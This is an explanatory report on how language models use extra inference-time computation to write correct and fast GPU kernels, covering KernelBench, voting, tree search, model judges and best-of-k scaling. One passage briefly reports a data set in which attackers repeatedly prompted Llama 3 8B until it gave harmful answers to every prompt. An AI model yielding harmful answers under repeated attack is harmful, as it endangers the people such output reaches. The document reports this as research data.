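# Inference-time search for GPU kernels: how language models trade computation for correct and fast code

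## GPU kernels, and why more computation at inference might improve them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips now also run most large neural networks. A GPU kernel is a function that runs in parallel on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation. Each layer of a neural network runs as one or more kernels, so kernel speed determines much of the cost of training and using the network. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that kernel quality often matters more to throughput and cost than the peak speed of the hardware.

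Experts take a long time to write good kernels. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the attention operation in Transformers, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer itself. Adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs then took until two years after their release. A language model can write a kernel in minutes, but a single answer is often wrong or slow. Inference-time search uses more computation to look for a better one. The model proposes many complete programs, called candidates, and a machine compiles, tests and times each one. The results may guide the next attempts. Inference-time compute here means all the computation used after training to answer one request, including the GPU time for running the candidates.

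### How a GPU runs a kernel

An ordinary processor starts, or "launches", a kernel, and the GPU then runs many copies of the same code, often millions, as parallel threads. Each thread uses its own index to work out which piece of the data to process. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* gives a minimal example that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread computes its position in the lists, checks that it is not past the end, adds the pair of numbers there and stores the sum, so adding a million pairs takes a million threads.

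Threads are grouped into blocks, and the blocks form a grid. A GPU has many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, and each block runs on one of them. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the hardware handles a block's threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. If half of a warp takes one side of an "if" and half takes the other, each half waits while the other runs.

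Two kinds of memory matter most. Shared memory is on the multiprocessor; it is small and fast, and the threads of one block use it together. Global memory, the GPU's main memory, is large and accessible to every thread, but much slower. On the H100, a data-centre GPU (NVIDIA, 2022), each of the 132 multiprocessors has 256 KB for shared memory and cache combined, or about 33 MB across the chip, compared with 80 GB of main memory.

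Each H100 multiprocessor also has 128 ordinary cores for 32-bit arithmetic and four Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the results in hardware. By NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the ordinary cores of an H100 together reach 60 trillion operations a second, and the Tensor Cores reach 500 trillion or 1,000 trillion, depending on the number format. A matrix multiplication that doesn't use the Tensor Cores can therefore reach at most an eighth of their peak speed, even if the code has no other inefficiencies.

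### What makes a kernel slow

Suppose a kernel moves $D$ bytes to and from main memory and performs $F$ arithmetic operations, on a GPU that can move $B$ bytes and compute $P$ operations a second. Its running time $T$ cannot fall below the larger of two numbers:

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{D}{B}, \frac{F}{P}\right)$$

A kernel is memory-bound when moving data takes longer than doing the arithmetic, so faster arithmetic won't speed it up. If the arithmetic takes longer, the kernel is compute-bound, and the programmer must use faster arithmetic units or do less arithmetic.

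Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, does this calculation for an A100, the generation before the H100. The kernel reads each 32-bit number in a list, multiplies it $r$ times and writes it back. Reading and writing a number moves eight bytes in total, so memory transfer and arithmetic take equal time when $r = 8P/B$. With $P$ at 19.5 trillion operations a second and $B$ at 1.5 trillion bytes a second, that is about 104 multiplications per number. With fewer, the arithmetic units wait for data. When he measured it, the running time hardly rose until about 64 multiplications. The lower figure makes sense because the advertised 19.5 trillion assumes combined multiply-and-add instructions. Plain multiplications reach half that rate, which lowers the predicted $r$ to 52.

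Most neural network operations other than matrix multiplication do far fewer than 50 calculations per number, so memory traffic limits their speed. The standard remedy is operator fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results need not go to slow memory. Horace He's example takes the cosine of every number in a list and then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels read the input, write the intermediate list, read it back and write the output. A fused kernel reads the input, takes both cosines while each number is on the chip, and writes only the output. For a billion 32-bit numbers on an A100, this cuts the time spent on memory traffic from about 10.7 milliseconds to 5.3.

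A kernel can also do unnecessary arithmetic. For example, multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, only scales each row by one number. A program that builds the full diagonal matrix and runs a general multiplication wastes nearly all its work. For very small inputs, neither limit may matter because the time goes into overhead. Horace He measured PyTorch, the most common software framework for neural networks, at about 280,000 tiny operations a second, or about 3.6 microseconds each, no matter how little they compute.

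Four pieces of software recur in the experiments. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and its programmers usually write what a single thread does. Triton is a Python-based language and compiler. According to Triton's *Introduction*, the programmer writes what happens to a whole block of data, and the compiler divides the work among threads and manages shared memory. Eager PyTorch, PyTorch's default mode, launches a separate kernel for each operation and so cannot fuse operations. The function torch.compile, according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023), captures the program's operations as a graph and generates faster code for it, using Triton on GPUs.

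### Why a machine can search for kernels

A program can judge a kernel much more reliably than an essay. A trusted, slower version of the same computation, the reference, usually exists already, so the program can run both on the same random numbers, compare the results, and time them. In this report, the checker is the automatic procedure that compiles a candidate kernel, compares its output with the reference, and times it. It needs no human, so a search can call it hundreds of times.

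Besides a grade, the checker produces diagnostic details. A compiler reports the line that failed, and a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, can identify the slow operation or poor use of memory. All of this output is called execution feedback when it goes back to the model.

The comparison cannot guarantee that a kernel is correct. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input. A checker can only sample inputs, and it accepts any candidate that passes on the sample.

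### The KernelBench benchmark

Most early experiments on this subject use KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton released in February 2025. In each of its 250 tasks, the model receives a short PyTorch program and the exact shape of its inputs, and must write a new program that computes the same thing faster. One task multiplies a matrix of 256 rows and 131,072 columns by one of 131,072 rows and 256 columns. The model chooses which operations to replace and how, and may write in CUDA, Triton or any other suitable language.

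Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation each, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. The baseline is hard to beat because PyTorch already runs these operations with kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years. Level 2 has 100 tasks that chain several operations, which creates opportunities for fusion. For each task, a script picked one heavy operation and two to five light ones to follow it, and a language model wrote the PyTorch code. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, including AlexNet and a small GPT.

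One Level 2 task in *KernelBench* multiplies two matrices, divides by two, sums each row and scales the sums. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel for it in which each thread handles one row, keeps a running total on the chip and writes a single number at the end. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page, this kernel ran about three times as fast as both eager PyTorch and torch.compile. It was still far from the best possible kernel because it kept the full triple loop. The task needs only the row sums, so a kernel can add up the columns of the second matrix once and multiply each input row by the resulting list, which removes most of the arithmetic.

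The checker generates five sets of random inputs in the prescribed shape and compares outputs with an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01. If the two are combined in the usual way, an output $a$ passes against a reference $b$ when $|a-b| \le 0.01 + 0.01|b|$, so any output from 1.97 to 2.03 passes when the reference is 2. The laboratory calls this tolerance generous and chose it to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. To check whether five inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty passed every time, the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned the wrong shape. However, all the inputs came from the same random generators, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of data.

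For timing, the checker runs each program three times to warm up and then 100 times, and takes the mean. The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so a value above 1 means that the candidate is faster. The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the share of tasks with a kernel that is correct and has a speedup above $p$:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

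Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Four invented tasks illustrate the formula.

| Task | Output correct | Baseline time | Candidate time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5.2 ms | 2.0 ms | 2.6 |
| B | yes | 3.3 ms | 3.0 ms | 1.1 |
| C | yes | 2.0 ms | 5.0 ms | 0.4 |
| D | no | 4.0 ms | 0.8 ms | 5.0 |

Three of the four kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 75%. Only A and B are both correct and faster than the baseline, so fast_1 is 50%, and fast_2 is 25%. Task D's kernel is fast but incorrect, so it does not count toward any of these scores. At $p = 1$, B counts as much as A, so a high fast_1 can come entirely from tiny speedups.

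Ouyang and colleagues did most of their timing on an NVIDIA L40S. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 864 billion bytes of memory traffic and 91.6 trillion ordinary operations a second for this card. The same calculation that gave 104 operations per number on the A100 gives about 850 here. Memory speed therefore limits almost every light operation on the L40S, and fusion can save a great deal of time.

With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest models tested in February 2025, reached a fast_1 of 12%, 36% and 2% on the three levels against eager PyTorch. OpenAI's o1 reached 10%, 24% and 12%. These scores depend heavily on the baseline. R1 scored 38% on Level 1 against torch.compile in its default setting, because torch.compile adds a fixed overhead that slows small kernels disproportionately. The scores are also out of date as a measure of what models can do. Yu and colleagues report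 that CUDA Agent, a 2026 system trained by reinforcement learning to write and profile kernels, beat eager PyTorch on 99% of Level 1 tasks. According to *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the benchmark's networks are no longer state of the art and a kernel can beat its baseline without the newest hardware features. *FastKernels* (2026) mentions numerical instabilities that a later version had to fix.

### The argument for spending more

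The case for inference-time search rests on four premises:

1. The model has some chance of writing a correct and faster kernel.
2. What the tools report makes later attempts better than blind ones.
3. The score used for choosing is a true measure of correctness and speed.
4. The speed gained is worth more than the search costs.

Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success, and in 2025 there were reasons to doubt that language models had that chance with GPU kernels. CUDA made up only 0.073% of The Stack v1.2, a large public collection of code, so models had little to learn from. When its prompt described the hardware, R1 tried to use Tensor Core instructions on about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, but most of those attempts did not compile. However, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4% to 37% on Level 2 when it could generate 100 candidates per task, so it had at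 least a small chance of success per attempt on some tasks.

More computation at inference could improve kernels even if compiler messages and timings were no help to the model, because one could still draw many independent candidates and keep the best. Only methods that revise earlier programs depend on useful feedback. These include tree search, which must also decide which program to revise. R1's rise from 36% to 72% on Level 2 over ten attempts with feedback is evidence that feedback helps, but weaker models in the same experiment did not always gain.

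A false score does more damage, because extra search then makes the outcome worse. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is wrong but passes the checker with a very fast time. A single attempt will almost never produce such a candidate, but a search over thousands probably will, and it will then keep that candidate because it selects the highest score.

Whether a search is worth its cost depends on how often the kernel will run. The Stanford laboratory notes that even a 5% speedup saves real energy and money at the scale of ChatGPT. A researcher who needs a kernel for one afternoon may never recover the cost of several hundred model calls and the GPU time to test the resulting kernels. KernelBench also checks each candidate at only one fixed input shape, so the measured speedup can be relied on only for data of that shape.

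## Chain of thought, self-consistency and tree of thoughts

A language model can use extra computation before it has a program to compile by reasoning longer about the task. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 introduced the best-known ways to do this: chain of thought, self-consistency and tree of thoughts. Their experiments used arithmetic problems and puzzles, and models that are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. Current systems still use all three methods, but they are harder to apply to GPU kernels.

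### Chain of thought

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it must answer a hard question with a single number, it can do very little computation before answering. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps first, and each step becomes part of the input for the next.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced this behaviour through the prompt alone. They placed eight examples before the question, each with a few sentences of working between its own question and answer. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working is that two cans of three make six balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes similar working for the new question before answering it. On GSM8K, a benchmark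 of school-level word problems, adding this working to the examples raised the score of PaLM 540B, a Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

The gain could have come from writing more tokens, so Wei and colleagues ran two controls on another Google model, LaMDA 137B. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and 6.1% when it gave the working after the answer. It scored 6.5% with no working and 14.3% with a normal chain of thought. The gain therefore depended on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer. Small models did not benefit from chain of thought. An 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and models of that size tended to write fluent chains that made no sense.

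Developers later trained models to write long chains without any examples in the prompt. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main technique. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are models of this sort, so their single attempts on KernelBench already included a long chain of thought.

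Reasoning of this kind is associated with much better code. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, tested two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest programming problems from early 2025. When each wrote one program per problem, the version that reasons at length solved 65.4% and the ordinary version 41.1%. The two versions were also trained differently, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

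For kernels, a chain of thought is most useful where the improvement is a matter of algebra. The row-sum shortcut that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel missed is a good case. One line of working, with $A$ and $B$ as the two matrices, is enough to reveal it:

$$\sum_j \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj} = \sum_k A_{ik} \Big(\sum_j B_{kj}\Big)$$

However, no amount of written working can establish whether the code compiles, or which of two block sizes runs faster on a particular GPU.

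### Self-consistency

One mistake in a chain of thought can make the final answer wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a wrong answer and judged 46% almost correct, apart from a calculation error or one missing step. If such mistakes are accidental, incorrect attempts should fail in different ways, while correct ones should reach the same answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different chain each time. They drew 40 chains per question, took the final answer from each and ignored the reasoning. The answer that appeared most often won:

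$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, and $m$ is the number of chains. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4% with the vote.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned a higher probability. The best weighting scored 74.1%, no better than counting every chain equally, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its chains. They concluded that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones very well.

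Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, though it need not have a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can still pick the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered. Voting can fail when many chains make the same mistake. Suppose each chain has a 0.3 chance of giving the right answer and a 0.4 chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the remaining 0.3 spread thinly over many other answers. The table compares voting (ties broken at random) with a perfect checker that recognises every right answer.

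| Samples | Vote picks the right answer | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 40 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 11% | over 99.9% |

Voting over ten samples does slightly better than drawing one, because the scattered answers rarely get enough votes to win. Beyond ten, each extra sample makes the most common mistake more likely to win. With a checker, extra samples help, because the chance that all ten are wrong is only $0.7^{10}$, or under 3%.

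### Voting on what programs do

Voting requires answers that can be matched, and Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Programs don't meet this condition, because two correct kernels can differ in variable names, loop order and block size. Counting identical texts would therefore give nearly every candidate one vote. One way round this is to ask the model which response agrees best with the others, a variant that Wang, Wang and Nie call universal self-consistency. But this relies on the model's own judgement, which voting was supposed to avoid.

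Programs offer a better substitute because a machine can run them. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, ran every sampled program on the same test input and compared the results. Two programs $p$ and $q$ have a disagreement $\ell(p,q)$ of 0 if their outputs match on all the inputs tried, and 1 otherwise. The method returns the program that disagrees with the fewest others:

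$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{q} \ell(p, q)$$

A program that crashes counts as disagreeing with every other program. The method requires a valid input but not the correct output. Shi and colleagues tested it with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries. A single query, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, was right 50.8% of the time. Choosing among 25 sampled queries by agreement raised this to 63.6%.

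DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used the same idea on a much larger scale. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it sampled up to a million programs for a problem but could submit only ten. It first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

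The grouping added little. With 100,000 samples per problem, AlphaCode's largest model solved 27.7% of the test problems without it and 29.6% with it. Most of the benefit of selection came from the example tests. Even with both steps, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than a perfect selector would have from the same samples.

A recent version, from *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs no example tests. It generates inputs by fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly alters an input and saves the variants that reach new parts of the code. It then runs every candidate on those inputs, splits the candidates into two clusters by behaviour and returns the program at the centre of the larger cluster. The selection step makes no model calls, and the whole method used about 4% of the input tokens that earlier methods used.

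Grouping by output has three weaknesses with kernels. The first is that many samples can make the same mistake. For example, average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its mean, and by default PyTorch includes the zeros it adds as padding at the image's edge when computing that mean. If most of the sampled kernels leave these zeros out, the largest group will consist of kernels that are wrong in the same way.

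Rounding also makes it harder to group candidates by their outputs. Two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last few digits, so the program has to treat outputs as matching when they are close enough. But two outputs can each match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008, and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 doesn't match 1.016. The groups then depend on the order in which the program compares the candidates.

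The last weakness matters most for GPU kernels, because agreement on outputs doesn't show which kernel is fastest. Suppose 60 of 100 kernels return the same numbers and form the largest group. If 59 of them use the obvious approach and one fuses the operations to run three times as fast, a random pick from the group finds the fast kernel one time in 60. To find it reliably, the search has to time all 60. When the search has a reference program to compare against, it can check correctness without a vote, so grouping by output is useful mainly when there is no reference, for instance when a programmer describes a new operation in words.

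### Tree of thoughts

If the first step of a chain is wrong, the rest of the chain is wasted, and because chains are sampled independently, the next one may begin with the same mistake. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lets the model stop after each step, compare several partial solutions and continue only from the promising ones. Each step is called a "thought" and, depending on the task, can be a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay.

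Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with the basic operations to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The search goes through three rounds:

1. From each partial solution it has kept, GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations.
2. GPT-4 rates what each proposal leaves as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over. It can see that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, and that 1, 2 and 3 are too small.
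3. The search keeps the five partial solutions with the best ratings and drops the rest.

This is breadth-first search, which advances all the surviving partial solutions together. It solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while single chains of thought solved 4% and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of the games, so the chains often contained a right answer that the vote missed, as in the table above. This may be partly because players can write a solution to this game in several ways, which splits the vote as it does with code.

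The tree cost $0.74 per game, against $0.47 for the 100 chains. It did better because about 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first equation, while the tree could drop a bad opening. Yao and colleagues also split the work between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The search solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31% when the roles were reversed. Good proposals mattered more than good ratings in this game, probably because positions are easy to rate when only two or three small numbers remain.

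Rating was harder in their second puzzle, 5×5 crosswords. Here they used depth-first search, which follows the most promising partial solution until it is complete or the model rates it hopeless, then goes back one step and tries another branch. The search got 60% of the words right, against under 16% for a chain of thought, and solved four of the 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word impossible because it did not know the word, and the search then abandoned a good branch. When Yao and colleagues switched off this pruning, the overall scores fell, but the search came across correct solutions to three puzzles it had missed. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes a newer search of this kind, also guided by the language model's own estimates, that reached 81% on the Game of 24.

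A half-written kernel is much harder to rate this way than a half-finished sum. It doesn't compile, so the checker can't measure it. Its final speed also doesn't build up step by step, because a kernel's running time is at least the larger of its memory time and its arithmetic time. Suppose a first design needs 4 milliseconds for memory traffic and 3 for arithmetic. Halving the arithmetic time leaves this lower bound at 4 milliseconds. But if a later step fuses two operations and cuts the memory time to 2 milliseconds, the bound falls to 2 milliseconds instead of the 3 it would have been without the first step. To rate the first step correctly, the model would have to foresee the second.

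Researchers who adapted tree search to code have mostly responded by changing what counts as a step. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses partial solutions as steps for mathematics, but for programming each step yields a complete program that the search can run. The paper builds on an earlier system that scored each program by the share of tests it passed and by a critic model's assessment. It drops the critic, which added only a marginal benefit, but keeps a trained model to rank plans, which tests cannot score because no code exists yet.

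### Asking the model to choose among finished programs

A complete program gives a judge more information than a fragment does. When no tests are available, a common way to use extra computation is to have the model read several candidates and pick one without running any. *JURIST* (2026) points out that generating more candidates helps only as far as the judge can recognise a good one. Its judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, learned from unit tests which choices were right and beat the other selection methods tried on two coding benchmarks.

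Untrained judges add less. In the LiveCodeBench experiment by Jiao and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3 wrote four programs per problem and ranked them itself, which raised its score from 65.4% for a single program to 68.7%. They then ran thousands of programs the model had written for other problems, and trained it to rank the ones that worked above the ones that failed. The score rose to 70.4% with the trained model as judge and the original as writer, and to 72.6% with the trained model in both roles, partly because training had also raised its score for a single program to 68.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from running programs during training, before the contest problems came up.

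*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared reading a program with running it. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a contest problem and one program, and asked for a verdict and, if the program was wrong, an input that would make it fail. By reading alone, the model found such an input for 16.1% of the wrong programs. When it could write and run its own tests, the figure rose to 40.6%, and after reinforcement learning it rose to 62.7%.

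The model also judged programs poorly when it only read them. On a new benchmark of 900 programs from 2026 contests, it was right about 66% of the time on the easier problems and 65% on the harder ones. Rejecting every program would have scored 67%, because two thirds of them are wrong. On the harder problems, letting the model run tests barely improved its accuracy until it was trained to use them well, which raised its accuracy to 84.5%.

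Deng and colleagues also tried training the model on the verdict alone. The model nearly stopped running tests, dropping from about five tool calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on new problems stayed below 60%. They fixed this by giving most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program. Anyone can rerun such an input to confirm that the program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

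The strongest current models are much better at judging code by reading it. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 94.8% of the easier programs and 82.4% of the harder ones without running anything. These results suggest that model judgement is useful for code, and it may keep improving. But high average accuracy doesn't make a judge dependable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes model judges of code as promising but fragile, because their decisions change with the model, the task format and the prompt wording. Outside programming, *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that an unrestricted judge did roughly no better than a majority vote, but the same judge became the best selector tested once it needed evidence to overrule the vote.

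A language model can also write tests to choose among its candidate programs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), the model writes several tests for each candidate, each with an input and an expected output. The method then runs every candidate on all the tests and keeps the one that passes the most. This helps only if the expected outputs are right and the tests separate good programs from bad ones. For a kernel, the reference program supplies the expected output for any input, so the model can concentrate on inputs that might expose a fault, such as very large values or a row of zeros.

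All of these experiments score programs as right or wrong, and speed counts only if a program exceeds a time limit. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a model can pick the faster of two correct kernels by reading them. A search rarely needs a model to do this, because it can time the kernels instead. Timing a two-millisecond kernel 100 times, as KernelBench does, takes a fifth of a second of GPU time, plus compilation. In one training run, by contrast, Deng and colleagues' judge typically wrote about 17,000 tokens to assess a single program.

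## Drawing many programs and keeping the best

The simplest search is best-of-$k$ sampling, in which only the checker evaluates candidates. The model answers the same prompt $k$ times without seeing its earlier answers, and the search returns the fastest candidate that passes. This works only if the first premise holds and each draw has some chance of success.

### From one draw to many

Suppose each candidate for a task succeeds with probability $p$. Success may mean passing the tests, or passing them and also beating the baseline. One candidate fails with probability $1-p$, and if the draws are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore

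$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, shows three short Python tasks that the model solves in one draw with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives very different chances of solving each task with repeated draws.

| Chance per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
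|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% | 598 |

If each independent draw succeeds with a small probability $p$, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ draws, so a task where $p$ is ten times smaller needs ten times as many. The $k$-th draw raises the chance of success by $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off between the expected score and the resources used to generate more candidates.

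In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen and colleagues draw $n$ candidates per task, count the $c$ that succeed, and estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible batches of $k$, taken from the $n$ candidates, that contain no success. With five draws and one success, there are ten possible pairs, six of which contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%. Putting the measured rate, one in five, into the first formula instead gives 36%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the failure rate $(1-p)^k$ falls most steeply at small $p$, so underestimating $p$ raises the predicted failure rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

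The estimator is undefined when $k$ is larger than $n$, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. If no candidate succeeds, it returns zero for every $k$ up to $n$, even if the true $p$ is one in a thousand.

Repeated draws also need some variety. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so 100 draws would give essentially the same program. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single draw and 0.8 for 100 draws.

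### KernelBench with up to 100 draws

Ouyang and colleagues ran this experiment on KernelBench in February 2025 with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives fast_1 against eager PyTorch on an L40S, where a task counts as solved if at least one candidate is correct and faster.

| Level | DeepSeek-V3, one answer | DeepSeek-V3, 10 draws | Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | Llama 3.1 70B, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
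| 1 | 6% | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% | 0% | 1% |

DeepSeek-V3 reached 37% on Level 2 with 100 draws, far less than the formula predicts for equally difficult tasks. If every Level 2 task had $p = 0.04$, ten draws would solve 34% of them and 100 draws would solve 98%.

Part of the mismatch arises because Ouyang and colleagues produced the single answers by greedy decoding and the repeated draws at a temperature of 1.6, so the 4% is not on the same curve as the 14% and the 37%. Those two can be compared directly. If all the tasks were equally hard, 14% after ten draws would mean a $p$ of about 1.5%, and 100 draws would then solve 78%. The measured 37% is less than half of that, so the tasks must differ widely in difficulty.

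DeepSeek-V3 did not write a single correct kernel for 34 variants of convolution in Level 1, with 100 tries at each. For one task, 100 failures are compatible with a $p$ of up to about 3%. But the 34 tasks are closely related, and if they share the same $p$, the 3,400 failures mean it is probably below 0.09%. A good chance of getting one correct kernel could then take thousands of draws per task. The first premise is therefore false in practice for this model and these tasks.

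### Why the average rises so slowly

The same pattern had appeared in a wider study the year before. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on benchmarks of mathematics, formal proof and programming. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one draw to 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, with 250 draws. Both models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves still matters. The share of problems solved, $c$, roughly followed

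$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

with fitted constants $a$ and $b$, both negative when $c$ rises towards 1. Put another way, $-\log c$ falls as a power of $k$, so each tenfold increase in draws divides it by the same factor. When $c$ is close to 1, $-\log c$ is nearly the share of problems still unsolved.

This is odd, because on any single task the failure rate falls exponentially: every extra draw multiplies it by $1-p$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy. They first checked the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems, one problem at a time, and found it. Then they looked at what averaging does. If $f(p)$ describes how the tasks are spread over different values of $p$, the share still unsolved after $k$ draws is

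$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

In the simplest case, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the integral is $1/(k+1)$. Ten draws leave 9% of the tasks unsolved, 100 leave 1%, and 1,000 leave 0.1%. By contrast, a single task with $p = 0.5$, the average in this set, would fail only 0.1% of the time after ten draws.

This happens because each batch of draws solves the easy tasks first. After $k$ draws, nearly all the tasks with $p$ well above $1/k$ have a solution, and the unsolved ones are mostly those with $p$ around $1/k$ or below. How fast the unsolved share then falls depends on how many tasks have $p$ close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the share follows a power law $k^{-b}$, with exponent $b > 0$, if and only if $f(p)$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero. With $b = 1$ the density is flat, as in the example. With $b = 0.5$ more of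 the tasks have $p$ near zero, and ten times as many draws cut the unsolved share only by a factor of about three.

Without such a crowd, the power law disappears. In one data set they examined, attackers repeatedly tried prompts meant to make models give harmful answers. Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the permitted number of tries, and its curve rose faster than any power law. If some tasks instead have $p$ equal to zero, the curve levels off below 100%. Brown and colleagues found an extreme example in Pythia, a family of small open models, which solved none of the contest programming problems with 10,000 draws per problem.

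### Would 1,000 draws have been better?

The KernelBench figures are consistent with both a plateau and continued growth. Suppose 37 of the 100 Level 2 tasks had $p = 0.046$ and the other 63 had $p = 0$. Ten draws would then solve about 14 tasks and 100 draws about 37, matching the measurements, and drawing 1,000 would add nothing. But a power law fits the two points equally well. Going from ten draws to 100 halved $-\log c$, from 1.97 to 0.99. Under the power law, going to 1,000 draws would halve it again, and about 60% of the tasks would be solved.

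Counting the successes on each task would help separate the two cases. In the first case, most solved tasks would have about four or five successes in 100 draws, while under the power law many would have only one.

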